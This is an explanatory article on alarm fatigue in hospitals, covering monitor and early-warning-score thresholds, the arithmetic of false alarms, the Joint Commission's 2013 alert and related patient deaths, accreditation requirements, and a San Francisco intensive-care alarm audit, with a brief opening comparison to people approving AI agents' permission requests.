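# Alarm fatigue and over-sensitive clinical thresholds

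## How clinical alarms work and why so many are false

Alarm fatigue is a slower, rarer or less careful response to alarms, which researchers attribute to exposure to many alarms that needed no action. Most writing about it concerns hospitals, where bedside machines sound when a measurement leaves a set range and nurses must call for help when a patient's score reaches a set number. If these cut-offs are set to catch nearly every emergency, they also produce many alarms for patients in no danger, and staff who have answered enough of those may start to answer late or stop answering. People who supervise AI agents may face a similar problem, since they can get into the habit of approving frequent permission requests without reading them.

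### The monitor at the bedside

A physiological monitor continuously measures a patient's heart rhythm, oxygen saturation, blood pressure and breathing, and sounds alarms automatically. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every signal, setting and alarm from the monitors at 77 intensive-care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. General Electric, which made the monitors, paid for the study.

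The simplest alarm compares a number with a lower and an upper limit. In San Francisco the limits for heart rate were 50 and 130 beats a minute, and a reading outside them for a few seconds set off two beeps. Rhythm alarms need more complex software that classifies heartbeats by their shape and timing. Six or more beats in a row that start in the heart's lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster, count as ventricular tachycardia, a rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping properly. Five or six seconds without a beat count as asystole, a stopped heart. The monitor also has alarms for its own faults, such as a loose electrode or a noisy signal. If the noise lasts long enough, the software suspends all rhythm detection, including for lethal rhythms.

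An alarm's sound depends on its grade. A crisis alarm repeatedly sounds three beeps, a warning beeps twice, an advisory beeps once, and a message appears as text without sound. Alarms for the most dangerous rhythms continue until someone silences them.

Monitors can also delay their alarms. In San Francisco's cardiac unit, they tracked the ST segment, a stretch of the heart trace that shifts when the heart muscle runs short of blood. By the usual criterion, a shift must last at least a minute to count as a temporary shortage. The alarms sounded sooner than that, and about nine in ten of the episodes ended within the minute. A longer delay would have prevented most of these alarms, but it would also have delayed the warning of a real shortage.

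The manufacturer ships the monitor with default alarm limits, the hospital replaces some of them with its own, and staff can then adjust the limits for one patient, though how freely they can do so varies. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) describes a children's hospital where physicians picked one of four preset profiles by the patient's age, and a nurse needed a physician's order to change the limits. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*, a 2023 survey of intensive-care staff, reports that limits commonly stay at the manufacturer's defaults or carry over from the previous shift.

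### The early-warning score

Most hospital patients are not in intensive care, and many wards don't monitor them continuously. Staff instead take measurements at intervals and use them to calculate an early-warning score. NEWS2, the version the Royal College of Physicians (2017) published for Britain's National Health Service, uses breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual figures), pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each measurement scores 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from the normal range, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more.

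A hypothetical patient breathes 22 times a minute (2 points) and has an oxygen saturation of 94% without extra oxygen (1), a systolic pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 95 (1), a temperature of 38.4 °C (1) and a clear mind (0). The total is 6. None of these values is extreme, and the pulse, pressure and oxygen would not have set off an alarm under San Francisco's limits. The score is meant to catch patients like this, who have several slightly abnormal measurements at once. A patient can reach 12, a very dangerous total, without scoring 3 on any measurement.

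The score also fixes whom to call, and how soon to look again. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out the steps:

| Score | Next check, at the latest | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | Nobody extra; routine checks continue |
| 1–4 | 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to call for help |
| 3 points for any one measurement | 1 hour | The patient's medical team reviews the case |
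| 5–6 | 1 hour | The nurse tells the medical team at once and asks for an urgent assessment |
| 7 or more | Continuous monitoring | A team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment |

In hospitals, escalation means passing a decision or a warning to someone with more authority or skill. A monitor sounds even when nobody is in the room, but an early-warning score has no effect until someone takes the measurements, adds up the score correctly and phones for help. A patient with a score of 2 may go several hours before anyone calculates the next one.

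### False, nuisance and actionable alarms

A false alarm signals a condition the patient doesn't have. Drew and colleagues print the trace behind one such alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Six of the monitor's seven views of the heart appeared to show this rhythm, but the seventh showed a normal heartbeat, and the pressure in the patient's artery had not changed. Since the seventh view came from electrodes on the left arm and left leg, the researchers guessed that a right-handed patient was doing something like brushing their teeth. The bedside screen routinely displayed only two views, both of which showed the false rhythm, so a nurse who checked it could easily have believed the alarm.

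A nuisance alarm is accurate but needs no response. One San Francisco patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, just over the alarm limit of 130. Over six days, the monitor produced 15,296 alarms for the fibrillation and 15,433 for the fast heart rate, an average of 211 an hour. All of them could have been accurate, but the staff already knew about the condition. The nurse could have raised the heart rate limit to 150 and changed the fibrillation alarm to a silent message, but did not.

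An actionable alarm signals an event that needs a response. In the same month, 12 alarms were for true ventricular tachycardia lasting at least 30 seconds, the duration at which treatment guidelines recommend acting. They came from six patients, all in danger of dying. Three had do-not-resuscitate orders and died. Staff tried to resuscitate the other three, and one survived to leave hospital.

These categories are less distinct than the examples suggest. Bonafide and colleagues avoid the words "true" and "false" because different studies mean different things by them. They call an alarm actionable if it was valid and led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or if it *should* have led to one but staff missed or misread it. Without that last condition, every emergency that staff ignored would be recorded as an alarm that needed no action. They classify equipment alarms, such as those from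 loose electrodes, as nonactionable (a term that here covers both false and nuisance alarms), even though someone has to come and fix the problem. Wilken, Hüske-Kraus and colleagues, in *Alarm Fatigue* (2017), prefer to call loose-electrode alarms "avoidable", since better electrode placement would have prevented them.

### Why rare events make for mostly false alarms

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is rare. Four quantities explain why. Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alarm. Specificity is the share of checks without an event that trigger no alarm. The base rate is the share of all checks in which the event is present. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that signal a real event, which is what a nurse responding to an alarm would most like to know.

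As an illustration with invented figures, suppose staff make 1,000 checks and the patient is deteriorating in 10 of them. The alarm's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Deteriorating | Not deteriorating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alarm | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The alarm catches 9 of the 10 emergencies. It also goes off in 10% of the 990 uneventful checks, which makes 99 false alarms. (In this arithmetic "false" means only that no deterioration lay behind the alarm, so it takes in nuisance alarms as well.) Of 108 alarms, 9 are real, about 8%, or one in twelve. The general formula is:

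positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Because emergencies are so rare here, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on how often the test raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. Perfect sensitivity would barely help, since only 10 of 109 alarms, or 9%, would be real. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 10 and make nearly half of all alarms real.

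The base rate in the illustration is plausible. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, put serious deterioration on general wards at about 0.02 per patient per day. At that rate, if a score had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about two in three alarms would be correct. If specificity fell to 96%, only about one in three would be. They also describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV test was repeatedly reactive. The test had nearly perfect sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, but so few young women like her had the virus that her chance of infection was only about 4%.

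A monitor faces worse odds than a score, because it checks so much more often. A heart that beats 80 times a minute beats about 115,000 times a day. Software that judged each beat separately and went wrong once in 10,000 would still give a dozen false alarms per patient per day. (Real rhythm software looks at runs of beats, so this is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem.)

A low positive predictive value is not necessarily a defect. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that most diagnostic tests would be unacceptable if half their positive results were wrong, but for an early-warning score that proportion means two brief assessments for each deterioration found, which may be worthwhile when the alternative is a death. They think there is a limit, though, beyond which more alerts will cause alarm fatigue. Choosing a score's cut-off with that limit in mind requires models and patient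 records.

Changing the cut-off also helps less than one might expect with alarms that misreport the patient's condition. A higher heart-rate limit would have reduced alarms for the patient with atrial fibrillation. It would do little about those caused by toothbrushing, because the same movement pushed the measured breathing rate to 162 a minute, beyond any sensible limit. Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues (2012) argue in *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* that higher limits produce fewer alarms and later warnings, but may barely change the rate of alarms from disturbed signals. For those, they suggest software that compares sensors. A steady pulse in the artery rules out ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping, even if the chest electrodes seem to show it.

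### Why makers and hospitals prefer sensitive settings

Whoever sets an alarm's cut-off has to choose between risking missed emergencies and risking false alarms, which harm different people to different degrees. If a monitor stays silent while a patient's heart stops, the patient dies, there is a record of the settings, and there may be a lawsuit. A false alarm takes half a minute of a nurse's time and wakes a patient, and probably nobody writes it down. The harm is real, but it is spread across everyone within earshot, and no single instance is serious enough to prompt a complaint to the manufacturer.

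Bitan and colleagues say that the wish for high performance and the fear of legal liability have historically pushed designers towards very sensitive alarms. Their source is a two-page article from 1983, and they cite no documents from manufacturers, so this account of motives is plausible rather than demonstrated. They add two further causes. Regulations in most places require hospitals to keep the alarms switched on, and each sensor has its own alarm because the devices developed that way, not because anyone chose it as the best design.

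Hospitals sometimes add to the excess alarms caused by manufacturers' settings. The San Francisco hospital, for example, changed the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a run of beats from the lower chambers of the heart at 50 to 100 a minute. Under treatment guidelines, this rhythm needs no drug treatment in hospital. The factory default was a silent message, but the hospital made it a two-beep warning. This produced 4,361 audible alarms in a month, none of which accompanied a cardiac arrest call. The hospital had turned other alarms down, so it was not following a blanket policy of caution.

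Sensitive alarms are also easier to tolerate where staff can easily check on the patient. *Hospital Is Not the Home*, a 2024 paper on monitoring patients at home, contrasts a ward, where a nurse can go and look, with a home, where a false alarm may mean waking the family or sending a paramedic. Home monitoring therefore needs more specificity. The designers of NEWS2 faced some of the same pressure, because each high score summons a doctor or a whole team. The Royal College of Physicians writes that too sensitive a score "would have overwhelmed hospitals", and its working group looked at how many alerts each possible cut-off would generate before it settled on 5 and 7, whereas alarms that only beep have no such limit on their number.

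Psychology may also contribute to false alarms. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler suggest in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012) that people are more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm. They offer this as one possible explanation of a laboratory result and did not test it directly.

### Three things that "alarm fatigue" can mean

Researchers have not agreed on what alarm fatigue is. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) searched 32 publications for a common definition and found that a significant portion offered a loose description or none. Their working definition includes sensory overload, emotional strain, gradual desensitisation and reduced responsiveness. This reflects the literature, but it combines at least three different reasons why a nurse might arrive late.

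The meaning of "alarm fatigue" closest to ordinary fatigue is that the nurse no longer notices the sound. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 intensive-care nurses in southwest China for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, and one said that after a long time "you kind of become immune to the alarm sounds". But the nurses also described newcomers who failed to notice an alarm right beside them, before they had been exposed to alarms for long. A missed alarm is therefore weak evidence of alarm fatigue unless we know how long the nurse has been hearing alarms.

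A nurse may also hear the alarm but discount it because the source has so often been wrong. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. According to writers for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2019), it is more likely when workload is high, and the mistrust may spread to similar devices. Some discounting is surely reasonable when, as in the illustration above, eleven alarms in twelve are false. A nurse who finishes drawing up a drug before checking the alarm will usually find nothing wrong, but will sometimes respond late to a real problem.

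Good judgement is hard to distinguish from alarm fatigue. Zhu and colleagues count a nurse who finishes a task before answering an unimportant alarm as coping well, and a nurse who pays little attention to alarms that seem "not that serious" as overloaded. The two would look much alike to an observer. Wilken and colleagues call the cry-wolf effect psychologically plausible but rarely demonstrated outside the laboratory.

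People who discount a monitor's alarms can still trust its silence. Wiczorek and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not checking while it is silent. The alarm in the illustration is wrong eleven times in twelve when it sounds and right 891 times in 892 when it is silent. A perfectly logical user would therefore comply with it cautiously but rely on it almost completely. Experiments can test whether real users separate compliance from reliance in this way.

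The remaining possibility is that the nurse hears the alarm, believes it and has no time to answer. The patient with atrial fibrillation set off an alarm every 17 seconds on average, and one nurse could not investigate each of those and also care for someone else. For reasons like this, Wilken and colleagues argue that alarm fatigue is better understood as a condition of the whole unit, including its equipment, routines and teamwork, than as a problem with an individual worker. Response times alone cannot distinguish a nurse who has learned to discount alarms from one who is busy with another patient. More accurate software might restore the first nurse's trust, but it would help the second much less unless it also reduced the number of alarms.

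## Incident reports: the Joint Commission's 2013 alert

Alarm fatigue became a national issue in the United States through reports of patients who died while their alarms went unanswered or never sounded. In April 2013 the Joint Commission, a non-profit body that inspects and accredits American hospitals, issued a three-page warning about medical alarms that drew on such reports.

Hospitals have good reason to heed the Joint Commission because many use its accreditation to show that they meet the federal conditions for treating patients under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The Joint Commission (2013) reported evaluating more than 20,000 organisations and programmes. It also keeps a database of sentinel events, which are events in a patient's care that lead to death, permanent harm or severe harm and do not stem mainly from the illness itself. Its staff use the database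 to write Sentinel Event Alerts, each of which describes one kind of event, explains its usual causes and suggests ways to prevent it.

The Joint Commission's 2013 alert, *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*, is only advice. It states on its first page that accredited hospitals "should consider" the information when they design their procedures, and should consider adopting the suggestions "or reasonable alternatives". A hospital could presumably read the alert, choose its own measures over every suggestion, and keep its accreditation.

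### Two deaths in Massachusetts

In January 2010 an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston after his heart slowed and then stopped over about 20 minutes. According to the Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010), ten of the nurses working that morning did not recall beeps from the central station or the warnings that scrolled across three hallway signs. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Drew and colleagues quote them as reasoning that the nurses' failure to recall the low-heart-rate alarms indicated alarm fatigue.

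That reasoning is incomplete, because people also fail to recall sounds they could not hear. Kowalczyk (2010), in *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem*, reported that the hospital's own inquiry found staff could not always hear alarms on a busy unit. The monitor's crisis alarm, which should have signalled a serious problem, was also off. Administrators did not believe anyone had silenced it because of the noise. The chief nurse, Jeanette Ives Erickson, suggested that someone might have switched it off during an earlier emergency, thinking this would only pause it.

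Within a day of the death, which investigators blamed on alarm fatigue, the hospital had disabled the off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors. It temporarily posted a nurse at each central station to listen for alarms, and planned to turn up the volume and install new speakers. These measures make sense if the problem was a confusing switch and a noisy ward, but they would do much less for nurses who had stopped noticing beeps.

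The other death was in August 2010 at UMass Memorial Medical Center in Worcester. A falling branch had struck a 60-year-old man on the head while he was cutting down a tree, and he was in intensive care after surgery. According to the Boston Globe's *‘Alarm fatigue’ a factor in 2nd death*, which draws on the state investigators' report, he was restless and kept removing his oxygen sensor, which set off an alarm for much of one day. A doctor told a nurse to give Ativan, an anti-anxiety drug, in small doses up to 5 milligrams, but didn't write the order that way, and the nurse gave all 5 milligrams at once.

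Around 5 p.m. the patient's monitors began sounding because his heart rate and breathing had sped up and his blood oxygen had fallen. About an hour later, a shriller alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. The investigators found no evidence that nurses had responded in between, although his nurse remembered seeing him around 5:15 and thinking he was all right. Staff resuscitated him, but the lack of oxygen had injured his brain, and his family withdrew life support several days later.

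The nurse told investigators that the hour of unanswered oxygen alarms resulted from updating a record in another patient's room and thinking that someone else had responded. That explanation differs from alarm fatigue, which the preceding day of needless alarms would suggest. The investigators also left open how far the drug error, rather than the slow response, had led to the death. The Joint Commission used this case as the only example in its alert and cited the Globe's article for it, but mentioned neither the drug error nor the nurse's explanation.

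The nurse's assumption was apparently common. Kathryn Pelczarski of ECRI, a non-profit organisation that studies medical devices, told Kowalczyk about units where every nurse was responsible for every alarm and each assumed that another would answer. A nurse can hear an alarm, believe it is real, and still make that mistake. The obvious remedy is a rule about who answers, which a hospital could introduce without changing any alarm limits.

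### What the Joint Commission counted

The Joint Commission based its alert of 8 April 2013 on 98 alarm-related events reported to it between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some function, and five needed unexpected extra care or a longer stay. Ninety-four of the events happened in hospitals, mostly in intensive care, general medicine, emergency departments and telemetry units, where staff monitor patients' heart rhythms remotely. Some of the injuries and deaths resulted from falls, delayed treatment, ventilator use and medication errors, so the events did not all involve heart monitors.

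The alert also cites a larger figure from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose database of device problems held reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. The Joint Commission's press release gave the period as four years instead of five and a half, which would make the yearly rate more than a third higher.

An earlier search of the FDA database by ECRI's staff found 237 alarm-related deaths for 2002 to 2004. The Boston Globe's *Patient alarms often unheard, unheeded* (2011) reported a little over 200 for the same period as the Joint Commission's 566. The Globe counted only deaths linked to alarms on patient monitors, but the Joint Commission's figure may also include ventilators and drug pumps. That could account for much of the gap, though the Joint Commission gives no breakdown.

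A breakdown by what went wrong would be more useful than the total. In an account for the Association of Health Care Journalists, the Globe's reporter describes reading the reports of 216 deaths and sorting them into categories. One was for alarms that sounded but that staff ignored or did not hear, and another was for monitors that someone had turned off or programmed wrongly. Only the first category could contain deaths in which a nurse heard an alarm and disregarded it, though in any given case the nurse may have been out of earshot.

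The alert ends with eleven recommendations. The first five match advice from ECRI and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a body for people who make, maintain and use medical devices. They advise hospitals to set up a process for managing and answering alarms in high-risk areas, and to list the devices there with their default settings. They also advise hospitals to write guidelines on which alarms are unnecessary and when staff may adjust the limits for one patient, and to inspect the equipment regularly. The other recommendations include training, replacing disposable sensors on schedule, checking that staff can hear critical alarms, and forming a team from several departments to review alarm incidents.

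### How much of the harm alarm fatigue explains

The Joint Commission gives counts for four contributing factors. The counts add up to 112, more than the 98 events, because an event can have several causes. The right-hand column below is an inference about whether fewer needless alarms would have helped.

| Contributing factor | Count | Would fewer needless alarms help? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inappropriately turned the alarm off | 36 | Yes, if the noise was the reason for turning it off |
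| Alarm system absent or inadequate | 30 | Mostly not |
| Alarm not audible in all areas | 25 | Only if other alarms drowned it out |
| Wrong alarm settings | 21 | Depends on whether the limits were too tight or too loose |

Alarm fatigue is not among these four. It comes first in a separate list of "other factors", which the Joint Commission adds to those in its database. The alert's central claim is that alarm fatigue is "the most common contributing factor", but the Joint Commission gives no count or source for this. To be more common than alarms that someone had turned off, alarm fatigue would have to have played a part in at least 37 of the 98 events. Perhaps it did. Hospitals may have under-reported it, because an investigator can check the position of a switch much more easily than a nurse's state of mind.

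The counted factors mostly describe alarms that were missing, off or out of earshot. Raising alarm limits alone would not have supplied the missing alarms or made the faint ones louder. The Joint Commission connects these problems to alarm fatigue, arguing that staff who are tired of constant noise turn alarms down or off. That is plausible, and it would mean that some of the 36 switched-off alarms resulted from alarm fatigue. The alert doesn't include a count of those, and in the Massachusetts General case, where the crisis alarm was off, the hospital thought noise was not the reason.

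Individual cases show how hard it is to separate these causes. The Massachusetts Nurses Association's *State reports detail 11 patient deaths linked to alarm fatigue in Massachusetts*, from December 2011, includes several deaths in which no alarm sounded for the emergency itself. At Tobey Hospital in Wareham, a dead battery left 87-year-old Edward Harrigan's monitor showing a flat line for more than two hours, and no alarm sounded when he had a heart attack. Linda Knyff, 47, died at Massachusetts General in January 2009 after her breathing tube slipped out of place and an apparent malfunction kept her monitor from setting off alarms at the nurses' station. In another case on the list, the hospital never found out who had turned the volume down.

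When staff miss or ignore a monitor's equipment warnings, a later emergency can go undetected. Before 77-year-old Madeline Warner died at UMass Memorial in 2007, her monitor had sounded low-battery warnings that nurses either didn't hear or ignored. The battery then failed, so no alarm sounded when her heart stopped. At St. Elizabeth's Medical Center in Brighton, a loose cable caused a repeated low-pitched beep that nurses said they did not hear, and they discovered too late that the patient had stopped breathing. Kowalczyk (2011) quotes the state investigators, who named alarm fatigue as a factor and wrote that staff "did not have a sense of urgency to address low- and mid-level alarms".

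The St. Elizabeth's case is better evidence of alarm fatigue than the nurses' failure of memory at Massachusetts General, because the investigators described a general attitude to minor alarms. The case also shows a risk of reducing alarms. Bonafide and colleagues classify loose-cable alarms as nonactionable in their study of response times, but a hospital that removed all nonactionable alarms would remove the only warning this patient's monitor could still give.

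The alert's best-known statistic is that 85 to 99% of alarm signals do not require clinical intervention. The Joint Commission cites the spring 2011 issue of AAMI's magazine *Horizons* for this, rather than a study of its own. About one alarm in seven needs action at 85%, but only one in a hundred does at 99%, so a nurse could reasonably treat monitors at the two ends of the range very differently. Studies in which experts check recorded alarms one by one are a better source for the percentage of alarms that need no intervention.

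In a footnote to the alert, the Joint Commission explains that most reporting is voluntary, that the reports cover a small proportion of actual events, and that nobody should use them to draw conclusions about frequency or trends. The UMass Memorial death illustrates why. It happened in August 2010, but the state health department did not hear of it until the following spring, several weeks after the Globe published its stories on alarm fatigue. The hospital gave no public reason for the delay. If press coverage prompts hospitals to report, reported deaths can rise after a newspaper investigation even when actual deaths do not.

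Even with better reporting, the database would also omit the many times a nurse ignored an alarm and the patient was fine, or answered one and saved a life, because an investigation starts from a death or serious injury. Without those cases, researchers cannot tell whether staff who hear more needless alarms are more likely to miss a real one. The reports do establish that alarms sometimes go unanswered for 20 minutes or an hour in well-equipped hospitals, and that patients have died when this happened.

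### From advice to an accreditation requirement

The Joint Commission had tried to fix alarms before. *Alarm system safety* (2013) says that one of the Commission's earliest National Patient Safety Goals, which bind accredited hospitals, covered the maintenance, settings and audibility of alarms in 2003 and 2004. The Commission retired the goal in 2005 because it felt the issue had received enough attention. George Mills, one of its engineers, told Kowalczyk in 2010 that inspectors in the early 2000s had found staff muffling alarms with gauze and tape. He said the practice stopped after an educational effort in 2005, but that the problem had come back in the previous year or so.

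The Joint Commission's March 2012 survey of the field drew almost 1,600 responses. Ninety per cent of the hospital respondents agreed that alarm management was a safety issue. Seventy per cent thought alarms were effectively managed, though fewer than half had an organisation-wide process for managing them. Early in 2013, before the alert, the Commission asked for comments on a proposed new goal. About 75 per cent of the 2,700 people who replied supported one, but some worried that nobody had agreed on solutions. ECRI's *Alarm Management as a Patient Safety Goal* (2013) dates the goal's publication to 25 June 2013, eleven weeks after the alert.

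The goal took effect in stages, and the Joint Commission has since cut it back. Two Joint Commission documents show the goal's current status. *Disposition of Changes for the Hospital Program* (2025) matches old requirements to new ones, and *National Performance Goals* (2025) contains the standards in force since January 2026.

| What the hospital had to do | Original deadline | In the 2026 goal |
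|---|---|---|
| Make alarm safety a priority for its leaders | 1 July 2014 | Deleted |
| Identify the most important alarms to manage | End of 2014 | Kept |
| Write policies for managing those alarms | 1 January 2016 | Kept |
| Educate staff about the alarms they are responsible for | 1 January 2016 | Absent |

To identify its most important alarms, a hospital has to consider what its clinicians say, how dangerous it would be to miss each alarm, whether the alarm is needed or merely adds to noise and alarm fatigue, its own incident history, and published guidance. Its written policies must cover suitable settings, who may change an alarm's limits or turn it off, how staff monitor and respond to alarms, and how they check that each one works and that people can detect it. These policy topics fairly closely match the failures the Joint Commission counted in 2013, including the silent and inaudible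 alarms.

The goal sets no maximum number of alarms per patient and no time limit for answering one, so a hospital can comply with a well-written policy while its wards stay as noisy as before. In *Hospitals put on notice*, Raj Ratwani, a specialist in how people use medical equipment, called the goal a good approach but wanted more guidance on how hospitals could safely reduce false alarms, which he considered the crux of the problem. It would take trials to show whether particular projects have reduced alarms without harming patients.

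The Joint Commission kept its alarm requirements when it cut many others. *Accreditation 360* (2025), its presentation on the new standards, reports that the Commission eliminated 48% of the requirements for hospitals, many because they duplicated federal rules. The Commission moved most of the remaining requirements that go beyond those rules into 14 National Performance Goals, which Joint Commission Resources (2025) describes as replacing the National Patient Safety Goals. Alarms now come under the first goal, which covers giving the correct patient the correct care at the correct time.

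The same goal requires hospitals to have written criteria for the early signs that a patient is deteriorating and for how staff should respond. The Joint Commission does not prescribe a particular score or cut-off, and it does not require a rapid response team. A hospital that chose a very sensitive cut-off and overwhelmed its doctors with calls could still formally meet the requirement. In 2013 the Joint Commission said that its alarm goal generally did not cover alerts from information technology systems, so the goal probably would not have covered a warning that a computer generates from a patient's score.

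### Incident data since 2013

More recent reports contain less about alarms. In the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025), 332 of the 1,575 reported events ended in death. About 4% of those deaths, or roughly 13, were classified as "clinical alarm response", a category that includes failing to recognise or respond to an abnormal rhythm on a remote heart monitor. Becker's Hospital Review's *10 most common sentinel events of 2022* lists seven events of this type, fatal or not, for the first half of that year.

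The figures don't show that deaths have fallen by almost half from the 2013 alert's average of about 23 a year (80 deaths in total). The older count covered any alarm-related event, including those with ventilators, and the newer category looks narrower. Some similar cases are now counted in other categories. Of the 126 events that the Joint Commission classified as delays in treatment in 2024, ten involved a slow response to a worrying heart rhythm. Total reports also rose from 933 in 2013 to 1,575 in 2024, and nobody knows how much of the increase reflects more harm and how much reflects more willingness to report it.

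Alarm fatigue is not among the ten leading contributors to delays in treatment that the Joint Commission lists for 2024. The top two, at 9% each, are staff not following policies and staff lacking the competence to recognise abnormal signs. An incident in which a nurse had stopped noticing alarms might well be recorded under either. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the Joint Commission will adopt a revised list of sentinel events in 2027, but reporting them will remain voluntary.

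## Alarm counts: how many need no action

In an alarm audit, researchers collect every alarm in a unit over some hours or weeks, whether or not a patient came to harm. They decide which alarms were real and which needed a response, then calculate the proportions.

### How researchers audit alarms

Alarm counts are easiest to get from the monitor's log, which records the type, start and end of each alarm. Logs can cover millions of alarms, but they don't record whether the patient was in danger.

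An observer at the bedside can supply that information by noting what set off each alarm and how staff responded. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, compared ways of classifying alarms for the Charité hospital in Berlin and considered bedside observation the most precise. But it is slow, because an observer can only record alarms as they happen.

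Experts can instead review stored waveforms, the traces of heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen from the seconds around an alarm. They can take their time, compare several signals and ask a colleague. A trace usually shows whether an alarm was false, but it is less useful for identifying a nuisance alarm, because that depends on what staff already knew about the patient and whether they could have done anything.

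Reviewers watching video can see that a child kicked off a sensor or that a nurse was already in the room, and researchers in Philadelphia used cameras to measure response times. Only observation and video record whether anyone came. An audit based on logs or waveforms counts the alarms staff are exposed to, but it can't show that the exposure slowed their responses.

### A month of alarms in San Francisco

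In the San Francisco study, Drew and colleagues combined logs with expert review. They included all 461 patients in the hospital's five adult intensive care units over 31 days, and recorded 2,558,760 alarms in 48,173 hours of monitoring.

| Kind of alarm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | 1,154,201 | 45% |
| Technical (noisy signal, loose electrode) | 791,632 | 31% |
| Measurement outside its limits | 612,927 | 24% |

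About 15% of these alarms, or 381,560, made a sound. The researchers report a rate of 187 per bed per day, which matches the total only if they counted just the occupied beds, about 66 on an average day. At that rate, each patient's monitor sounded about once every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would have heard an alarm about every four minutes, not counting those from neighbouring beds.

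A third of the alarms (854,901) were for premature ventricular contractions, early extra beats from the heart's lower chambers. Most of these alarms appeared only as text. In the late 1960s doctors thought the extra beats led to lethal rhythms, and coronary units had standing orders for nurses to treat them with drugs, so manufacturers wrote software to detect them. In 1989 a trial found more deaths among patients on such drugs than among those on a placebo. Doctors have not considered the beats a reason for treatment since then, but the monitors were still reporting them in 2013.

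Four nurse scientists judged all 12,671 alarms of six rhythm types. For each alarm they saw a ten-second recording of all seven views of the heart, plus any pressure, oxygen and breathing signals, and they could scroll back and forth through the record. They followed a written protocol for deciding whether an alarm was true. An asystole alarm, for instance, was true if arterial pressure fell to nearly zero at the same moment, and false if a heartbeat was visible in any of the seven views. Pairs of reviewers who separately judged the same 300 alarms agreed on 95% of them.

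| Rhythm alarm | Judged | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow beats from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 1,219 | 96.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 4,135 | 94.8% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 1,963 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 3,352 | 86.8% |
| Asystole | 792 | 531 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 51 | 32.3% |
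| All six | 12,671 | 11,251 | 88.8% |

The 88.8% false-alarm rate covers only six kinds of rhythm alarm, which made up about 3% of the audible alarms. No one judged whether the alarms for oxygen, blood pressure or heart rate limits were false, or the 161,931 breathing alarms, which would have made up about two-fifths of all audible alarms under the hospital's default settings. However, the reviewers noticed that the breathing trace was often flat in patients they knew to be breathing adequately, so many of the breathing alarms were probably false too.

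False-alarm rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the type of alarm. Two in three alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes without treatment, were true. A nurse who treated all rhythm alarms alike, having learned that nine in ten were false, would be making a serious mistake with ventricular fibrillation alarms.

A few patients had a large effect on these figures. One patient produced 5,725 of the judged alarms, or 45%. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still be false. Another patient accounted for 334 of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, and an implanted device ended each of those episodes.

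Drew and colleagues excluded the patient with the implanted device when they examined how often true ventricular tachycardia needed treatment. Of the remaining 168 episodes, 25 lasted at least ten seconds, and only 12 of those reached the guidelines' 30-second threshold for treatment. The 93% that ended before 30 seconds were too brief to treat. Having monitors wait 30 seconds before sounding would still be dangerous, because all 12 of the longest episodes were cardiac arrests. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms, and the hospital's head of cardiac electrophysiology wanted to be told about any episode longer than ten seconds.

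The researchers could not count emergencies for which no alarm sounded. They were confident that the monitors had missed no lethal event, because multiple alarms preceded each of the 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests that month. This is fairly weak evidence, because a monitor that sounds every eight minutes will sound before almost any event. They also wrote that it is not surprising if staff ignore alarms when only one in ten indicates a true arrhythmia. They may well be right, but they collected no data on how staff responded.

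General Electric paid for the study and built a special version of its data-collection system for it. According to the paper, the company had a minimal role in the design and none in the analysis or the decision to publish. The results reflect poorly on the company, since the researchers blame its software for many of the false alarms. But nearly all the remedies they suggest are new monitor features, which hospitals would have to get from manufacturers.

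### Where the false and needless alarms came from

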